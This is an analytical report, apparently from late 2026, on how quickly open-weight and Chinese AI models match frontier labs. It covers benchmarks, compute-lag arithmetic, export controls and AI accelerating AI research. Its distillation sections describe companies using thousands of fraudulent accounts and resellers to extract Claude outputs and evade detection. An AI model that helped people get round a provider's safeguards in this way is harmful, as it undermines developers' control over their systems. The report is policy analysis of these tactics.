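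Open models seem to have matched Mythos Preview's general ability sooner than scaling01 projected. His central projections were about nine months for Moonshot and eleven for Chinese developers as a whole. He estimated Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 161, about the same as the later Claude Fable 5's 160. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already above Fable 5 on the index Raschka used when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, seven months after the Mythos announcement. This comparison relies on two different indexes, so the seven-month estimate is rough.

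### Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI launched as a service on 23 October, came within three points of the top of Artificial Analysis' general ranking, as Kimi K3 had in July. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training, where a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page places it fourth with 55 points, behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, but ahead of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

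Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's flagship for four days, and it became available to download only after that lead had ended. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version, on which Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, although no model had changed. A day later Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that the model was open only to selected users.

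The changes to the index are more informative than the ranking. Artificial Analysis dropped an office-work test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 both scored above 1,800 and were within 20 points of each other. It added a scientific research test, in which models run analyses from a command line, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on it while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. It also raised the share of the index based on private questions or hidden answers to 60%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that remained in the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model at 67%. Kimi K3 had scored 13% three months earlier.

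Neither index is really fairer than the other, because the old one gave more weight to what open developers had already caught up on, while the new one gives more to what they hadn't.

Ordinary users notice much less of a difference. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the mid-November results, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th with 1,485. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 41-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The older Kimi K3 scored two points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these votes barely reflect the improvements that moved the newer model up the other ranking.

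### Research mathematics

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and until 2026 few people expected AI to solve famous unsolved problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the change to May, when OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

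Anthropic responded on 20 November, when its mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. On the same day Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the function that governs how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

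Navier–Stokes is the only problem that both companies solved, and the lag was seven to twelve weeks, depending on which day in September we count from. Even that probably overstates the distance between the companies, because Alpöge and Buckmaster were already working on their proof when OpenAI published.

Google DeepMind has comparable results. Its system AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for more than 50 years, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想* (张, 2026) reports that the simplest version of the system, little more than a commercial language model connected to Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but needed more computing power for the harder ones. On 2 and 3 December, DeepMind posted two papers, totaling 261 pages, that claim to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra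 conjecture, which predicts the average size of certain algebraic structures. An internal team of AI agents generated the arguments. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody outside the company can check the proof yet, because DeepMind has not published the Lean code.

Three laboratories have used AI to settle mathematical research problems that had been open for decades, all within about six months. The results vary greatly in importance, with the Riemann hypothesis far above the rest.

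It is unclear whether anyone has used an open-weight model to prove a comparable theorem. Proving the same theorem again would show little now that the argument is public, so a better test would be an open problem of similar difficulty. Benchmarks suggest that open models are some way behind. In July, Kimi K3 still scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45% of a private set of research-level physics questions, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. However, DeepMind succeeded with its simplest system, which suggests that an open model wouldn't need a complex system built around it to prove new theorems. It would need to be as good as the commercial model DeepMind used, and its users would need to pay for the computing.

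### Which abilities spread quickly

| Breakthrough | Next closed rival | Open-weight model | How complete the open match was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 11 to 12 months | 16 months | Rough; a close match with GPT-4o came at 21 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 69 days (DeepSeek's preview), 98 days (Google) | 130 days | Good on mathematics, weak on tasks with many steps until May 2025 |
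| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2 days | 131 days | Same score, but on public problems and with a specialised model |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Under a month | 100 days to Kimi K3's launch | Finished the network attack once in ten attempts; no severe exploits |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | 7 to 12 weeks | Unclear | Behind on hard mathematics and physics tests |

These five cases are not a random sample, since they are famous partly because rivals rushed to match them. A breakthrough that nobody could copy might look quite different. Still, the first respectable open version of each of the middle three arrived after 100 to 131 days, though each lacked something important at the time.

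Open developers caught up fastest on problems with short answers that are easy to check. CAISI tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, against GPT-5, released three months earlier. Kimi scored slightly higher on one set of competition mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, and the two models were within a point of each other on broad knowledge. But on hacking puzzles, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

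Followers may catch up fastest on work for which they can build many realistic practice tasks, and software offers far more of those than laboratory science does. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 on a test of extended coding, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 46.3, but it scored 38.1 on the scientific research test, where Opus scored 63.3. Both tests involve long chains of actions, so task length alone probably doesn't explain where followers lag, though the first R1 and the cyber range both fit that explanation. Reliability also seems to lag behind the first success, as Kimi K3's single completed attack suggests.

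AI research mixes the two kinds of work. Part of it is writing fast, correct code, and scaling01 found that Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 were level at the frontier in writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Another part is choosing experiments and interpreting the results. This is closer to the scientific work in which the best open model was still far behind in October.

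## Why do followers catch up, and what could stop them?

Followers catch up partly because training a model to any given level gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace this to two trends. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together these rates make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a standard image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

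### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the leader as much as anyone. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already made this distinction for methods that let developers train on less data.

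Suppose a leader spends $100 million on training a model, a follower spends $5 million, and training gets 3.6 times cheaper every year. After about 2.3 years, the follower can afford to train the leader's old model. But by then another $100 million buys the leader twenty times as much training as before. If neither budget changes, the follower stays 2.3 years behind, however cheap training becomes.

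The gap does close when a task has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had little room to improve and everybody else caught up. Some everyday uses of chatbots may be close to such a ceiling, which would explain why the Arena voters described earlier barely distinguish the top models. AI research has no obvious ceiling. Pilz and colleagues also point out that even a tiny lead can be worth a lot where rivals compete directly, as in financial trading.

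In practice, budgets have not stayed the same either. The leaders have raised theirs much faster than smaller developers could, which widens the gap.

### The arithmetic of the lag

A simple formula shows how long a follower with fewer chips should take. It uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the leader's computing power grows by a factor *k* each year and the best methods become *g* times as efficient. The leader's effective compute is then proportional to *(gk)^t* after *t* years. A follower has a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power and learns each new method *d* years late, so its effective compute is *f · (gk)^t · g^(−d)*. The lag is the extra time the follower needs to reach the level the leader had at time *t*:

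*lag = (ln(1/f) + d ln g) / ln(gk)*

A follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power that learns new methods three months late has *f* = 1/5 and *d* = 0.25. If *g* = 3 and *k* = 4, the top of the fraction is 1.61 + 0.27 = 1.88 and the bottom is ln 12 = 2.48, which gives a lag of 0.76 years, or about nine months. Nearly eight of those months come from the shortage of chips. The delay in learning new methods adds only 1.3 months, because it lowers the follower's effective compute by about a quarter, which the follower soon makes up at this pace.

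The value *k* = 4 matches the growth Pilz and colleagues report for the largest models, whose training compute doubled every six months from 2010. Their figure for image algorithms corresponds to *g* = 2.5. Leading companies now publish too little about their models for outsiders to estimate either number well for 2026.

More recent figures for *f* are available, at least for whole countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cites an analysis that found the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and is campaigning for those restrictions.

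| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Where the share comes from | Lag if *g* = 3, *k* = 4, *d* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | Example above | 9 months |
| 1/11 | China and the US under tighter controls | 13 months |
| 1/25 | Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | 17 months |
| 1/50 | Huawei and Nvidia, 2027 | 20 months |

Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the last three rows fall within that range. But several companies share each country's chips and also use them to serve customers, so a national ratio is weak evidence about any particular pair of developers.

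Actual lags are much shorter than these. If we keep the same *g*, *k* and *d* and solve the formula for computing power, a lag of 93 days, like that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, implies that Moonshot AI had 70% as much as the leader, which is hard to believe of a Chinese start-up under export controls. Part of the explanation is that the 93 days start when the public could use the leader's model, whereas the formula starts when the leader finished training it. Adding the 114 days that Cloutier and colleagues estimated for Claude Fable lowers the implied share to about a third. That still seems high, so Moonshot probably has other ways of catching up.

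The formula leaves out several of these. It assumes that followers learn only methods, although they can also copy a rival's outputs or steal its model. It equates effective compute with ability, but a follower can concentrate on a few valuable skills. Z.ai's main models, for example, could not process images as of August 2026. The formula also holds *f* constant, although the lag grows by 3.3 months each time the follower's share halves.

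Faster progress shortens the lag, as long as both sides benefit from it. If methods improved tenfold each year instead of threefold, the follower in the example would be seven months behind instead of nine. But the leader's effective compute would be 8.9 times the follower's, up from 6.6 times, so the follower would be further behind in ability despite the shorter lag. The formula fails if AI speeds up research mainly for the company that has the best AI, because the two sides no longer have the same *g*.

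### Methods, staff and the knowledge that something works

How quickly followers learn new methods depends a lot on what the leaders publish, and the leaders now publish less. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, improvements in efficiency now spread mainly when employees change companies.

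Researchers can move easily between San Francisco companies, but a developer in Beijing has a harder time hiring them. Chinese developers do have plenty of researchers of their own. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In *GLM-5.3*, from his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert stresses that Z.ai has very close ties to Tsinghua University, and he thinks it probably uses its computing power far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

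Rivals also learn just from seeing that a result is possible. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview, but anyone could see that letting a model reason at length improved its answers, and DeepSeek had a competing preview 69 days later. A developer that knows which research direction works can devote all its computing power to it and skip the failures. It is hard to say how much this helped DeepSeek, because it may already have been working on the idea. A leader can prevent this only by keeping its results secret, and a company can't do that with a model it wants to sell.

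### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower copy some of what a rival's model has learned without knowing the rival's methods. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

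Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

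The accused companies wanted more from Claude than answers to copy. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, then used this as examples for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers so that a model in training could learn from the grades. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

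The numbers grew over the summer. EconoTimes lists figures from a September report in which Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The daily averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
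| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot over the same months, but the strongest open models of the second half of the year came from Moonshot and Z.ai. This suggests that distillation may not be the main reason for Chinese progress, since if it were, we might expect the heaviest user to have the best model. However, some exchanges are surely worth much more than others, and Anthropic may have missed much of the traffic.

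In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions, as The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports.

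Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only about five weeks after Fable became public, which limits how much Fable could have contributed to it. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before Fable's release and could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of how these companies develop models (quoted in SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims and said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses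 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

The advisory said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). By comparison, Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens before the final stages, according to the Hugging Face profile *GLM-5*. The distilled text is therefore a tiny part of the training data, but it could still matter a lot because developers use it late in training, when a few thousand good examples can change how a model works.

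### How much of the lag does distillation remove?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation takes off the gap, and well-placed sources disagree about how much it matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

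Lambert doesn't think distillation is the major factor either. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but gave it much more practice on tasks, in more varied simulated environments. A developer can't copy those environments, or the systems needed to run them at scale, from a chatbot's answers. Lambert gives more weight to release delays. He thinks Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and Chinese developers use that time to keep improving.

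The tests of Kimi K3 offer some evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why the model did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer copying Claude would get many good programming answers but few working exploits.

But a month after Kimi K3, Z.ai showed that a Chinese developer could get past this limit by itself. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company rewarded its model during training for finding security flaws. The model more than doubled its predecessor's score on the exploit benchmark, although Z.ai had not aimed to improve that skill. The same filters would have stopped a distiller from copying most of this improvement, so it probably came from Z.ai's own training.

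The formula gives a rough upper limit. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, Moonshot should be about nine months behind. It was nearly seven months behind, counting from the end of the leader's training, so distillation and everything else would account for the remaining two months or a little more. With an eleventh of the computing power, they would account for about six months. The estimate depends mostly on how many chips Moonshot can use, which outsiders don't know.

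Distillation cannot put a follower ahead, however large its effect. It works only on models the follower can query, so it does not help close the gap to models a leader keeps for internal use.

### Measures against distillation

American developers are making distillation harder. Anthropic has built classifiers that recognise suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts, and shares what it finds with other companies and cloud providers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in an October update that early results showed a 90% to 99% drop in the data and reasoning tokens distillers could extract. The measures caused honest customers minor inconvenience, because some had to change their software and the filters could block a few harmless requests, fewer than 0.1%.

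These figures come from the company that built the defences, but a Chinese source supports them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, says Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that's true, distillation contributed more to Z.ai's progress than Lambert believed in August.

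Defences against unauthorised distillation are only as good as those of the least careful leading developer. According to the September advisory, Chinese companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so a developer shut out of one can turn to another. The law does not help much either, because export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Fortune (2026) noted in June. Any new rule would need to separate it from legitimate distillation, which the White House wants to protect. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

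### Stolen weights

A follower that stole a leader's weights would have the whole model at once, and could run it without filters, retrain it, and distil from it as much as it liked. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and large terrorist groups among those who might try to steal weights.

The formula suggests that if a follower is nine months behind, stealing the leader's model gives it that model's abilities nine months early. After those nine months it would have trained an equally good model anyway, so it is no better off unless it has used the stolen model to speed up its own work or has stolen the next one. The theft could still be decisive if the stolen model is the first that can replace AI researchers. A follower that also stole the training code would benefit for longer, because it would learn the leader's methods too.

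There is little public evidence about this channel, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce a theft. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in early 2023, when Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers and somebody posted it online within about a week. Better security would make theft harder, though some writers doubt that any company can keep a determined state out. A thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model.

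### Shared suppliers and investors

Competing developers buy from the same suppliers, which makes it hard for any of them to keep an advantage in equipment. Nvidia sells chips to most of them. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would get computing power from SpaceX, which develops its own AI models. Developers also share investors. Microsoft, for years OpenAI's main backer, agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic, and so did Nvidia.

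Leaders and followers also share suppliers of training data. Lambert reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same practice environments that the American leaders use. He is unsure how large this trade is. If it is substantial, it would help explain how Z.ai could catch up through practice, and defences against distillation would not stop the trade.

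Some leaders are trying to depend less on the suppliers they share with followers. Google and Amazon design their own chips and also rent them out, but Pilz and colleagues think the companies' own teams probably pay less and get the chips earlier. The larger obstacle for followers is that a government can forbid suppliers to sell to them.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. According to Anthropic's policy paper, Chinese developers have got around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them remotely, which was legal because the controls did not cover it. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in data centres in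 Southeast Asia.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits renting by requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing all such access could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. The same restrictions could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

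If a follower released a new model every twelve months instead of every six, its average lag would grow by three months and its maximum lag by six, even if each new model were as good as before. Smaller updates in between, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would reduce the added lag.

How far China can replace the missing chips with its own is disputed. Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to a Reuters report cited in the Hugging Face profile, so a Chinese developer can build a strong model without Nvidia. Getting enough chips is harder. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reports that Z.ai publicly appealed to chip suppliers for help ten days after releasing GLM-5 in February. Anthropic says China still can't make advanced memory chips in large numbers.

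One argument against the controls is that scarcity forces Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods also takes a lot of computing power, because researchers need it for their experiments. In the formula, a follower with a small *f* would then also have a long *d*, and the lag would be longer than the table suggests. Lambert's view that Z.ai gets more out of each chip than its American rivals supports the scarcity argument. Anthropic and Lambert could both be right if scarcity has led Z.ai to use less computing power with today's methods but leaves it less able to find new ones.

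### Will Chinese developers fall further behind?

Several forecasts from late 2026 predict that Chinese models will fall further behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that export controls and the crackdown on distillation may leave them up to nine months behind. An article from Just Security puts the past average at about seven months, so even a nine-month gap would be a modest change and well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

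There was little sign in 2026 that followers had stopped catching up. In August Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Barry's independent estimate was much less favorable, putting the model six to seven months behind on cyber, but that lag was no worse than those of earlier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro then arrived with one of the shortest lags on record. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size thanks to a new design. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have found a way to make up for some of the computing power it can no longer rent.

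However, almost all of this evidence predates the obstacles. Developers trained the 2026 models on rented American chips, and for most of the year they could distil from American models with far less interference. The rule on overseas data centres was only two weeks old at the start of December, so its effect will first be visible in models released in 2027.

The lag seems most likely to increase moderately. If the rule cut a Chinese developer's computing power in half, the lag would grow by a little over three months under the formula, and a cut of three quarters would add nearly seven. Losing distillation might add a few more. A two-year lag would probably require the controls to work almost perfectly for a long time, and Chinese companies have found ways around every earlier version. If Moonshot and Z.ai still release models within three months of the leaders in the second half of 2027,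 it will be hard to argue that either chips or distillation mattered as much as Washington believes.

Leading American developers can also lengthen the lag by releasing less, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview and Google with Gemini 4 Carbon. Distillers can't copy a withheld model, but it earns much less money, which the leaders need to buy chips. With rivals only weeks behind, a company that withholds a model for commercial advantage risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't.

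### Why developers give models away

For anyone who cannot train a large model, the lag depends on whether someone else publishes one. Developers have had good reasons to publish them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that open models would keep it from depending on a competitor's closed platform.

Chinese developers have other reasons to release open weights. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing wants influence through worldwide use of Chinese AI, even if the most powerful model is American, and therefore favours systems that are cheap, open and easy to export. Open weights also let foreign customers who hesitate to trust a Chinese company run its model on their own machines and keep their data. Z.ai reportedly earns about $1 billion a year, largely by installing models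 at customers' sites. A good result on a public ranking also lifts its share price, which helps it raise money for the next model.

A shortage of chips probably adds to these incentives. A company that cannot serve all its users can publish its model's weights and let hosting companies elsewhere serve them. Export controls might therefore slow Chinese developers but make them more willing to release their models.

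The cost of giving a model away is rising quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023, so the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. To stay equally close to the frontier, a developer of open models has to increase its spending at the same rate, even though anybody can download its models for free. If its budget stays flat, its computing power relative to the leader's shrinks by that factor each year, and its lag grows by about five months a year.

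Meta has already changed course, and its best model of April 2026, Muse Spark, was closed. Anthropic wrote in a May policy paper that Chinese developers also seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Alibaba did so with Qwen 3.6 Plus, but Moonshot and Z.ai have since published the weights of their flagships. A company that catches up completely would have less reason to publish its weights, since it could charge for the best model in the world. So open models will probably remain at least a little behind, even if open developers become as capable as closed ones.

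Governments could also stop open releases. Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for openness and open source in a July 2026 speech. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that his next point demanded security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. Models' stronger hacking skills make that choice harder. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The US administration has defended open models, but Lambert's July essay "6 months to live for open models", listed in his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), discusses the risk that vague federal oversight ends in a ban.

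One developer that keeps publishing strong models is enough to supply everyone else, so the incentives don't have to last for every developer. If all the Chinese companies stopped publishing them tomorrow, the best new open models might come from Amazon, and judging by its Ergo model, the lag would be about six months. The lag would keep growing only if Amazon and the other remaining developers also stopped.

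## Would AI that does AI research widen the lead?

AI that does AI research could widen the lead. A company uses its best model to find better training methods, then uses those methods to train a better model, which finds the next methods sooner. A rival with a weaker model gets less help at every step, and it can keep a constant lag only if its research speeds up as much as the leader's.

The end point of this feedback loop is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not reached that point, but its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though, and the loop widens a lead only if the extra work produces better models.

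### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI supplies more research labour, but improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means algorithms, training data, better ways of using a finished model, and every other source of AI progress except more computing power.

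*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025, for the research group Forethought) assumes that once AI does all the research, research labour is proportional to the level of software. If *r* = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the one before, but there are also twice as many AI researchers, so it takes the same time. If *r* = 2, the work grows only 1.4-fold each time while the workforce doubles, so the doublings speed up. If *r* = 0.5, the work quadruples each time, so the doublings slow down.

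In general, if one doubling takes a time *T*, the next takes

*T · 2^(p(1/r − 1))*.

The exponent *p* is small when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way or when extra labour achieves little without more computing power. It affects how sharply the doublings speed up or slow down, but not which of the two happens. With *p* = 1 and a first doubling that takes four months, the times in months are:

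| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

At *r* = 2, the doubling times add up to less than 14 months however many we include, so software would become infinitely good in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's equation from 2008. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by setting a ceiling on how efficient software can become. They lower *r* slightly with each doubling, so it reaches zero at the ceiling.

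### How big the jump could be

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a developer has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. They hold computing power constant and choose ranges for three inputs. Software progress is initially 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The returns parameter is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting level. They run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges and get the following probabilities.

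| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Recent AI progress has come from both chips and software, and Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half. Software alone would therefore need to make six years' worth of software progress, at the recent pace, to match three years of overall progress.

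They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They also estimate a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial speed-up, but that estimate follows almost directly from the range they chose for *r*. Their estimate of the ceiling involves a lot of guesswork. Growing computing power would make progress faster than in the simulation, while pauses for safety tests or legal review would make it slower.

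The simulation covers a single developer, but we can use it to estimate how far a rival would fall behind. If a leader makes three years of ordinary progress in four months, a rival four months behind will at some point be three years of ordinary progress behind. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is 42 points, about five times the gap between open models and the frontier in May 2026.

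### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Even a much smaller speed-up would matter. Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year and a follower is 8 points, or about seven months, behind. Then AI doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year. The follower might get the same speed-up about seven months later, when it has an equally good model, or it might never get it.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap and lag if the follower's pace doubles one lag later | Gap and lag if the follower never speeds up |
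|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points, 7 months | 8 points, 7 months |
| 7 | 16 points, 7 months | 16 points, 7 months |
| 12 | 16 points, 7 months | 22 points, 9 months |
| 24 | 16 points, 7 months | 36 points, 15 months |

For the first seven months, the follower stays seven months behind in both cases, because it is still passing through levels that the leader reached at its old pace. The gap between their levels meanwhile doubles. At the end of those seven months, a follower that isn't going to speed up would need almost 14 months to reach the leader's current level.

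The fairly stable lags that Epoch AI and others measured in 2026 therefore don't rule out that AI doing AI research had already begun to widen the lead. Finding out sooner requires measuring the leader's own pace, preferably including its unreleased models.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, made such a measurement at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

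The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the index rising about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, nearly the doubling in the example above. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Both explanations concern how Anthropic's models score, so the 1.4 is weak evidence of how fast its rivals are improving.

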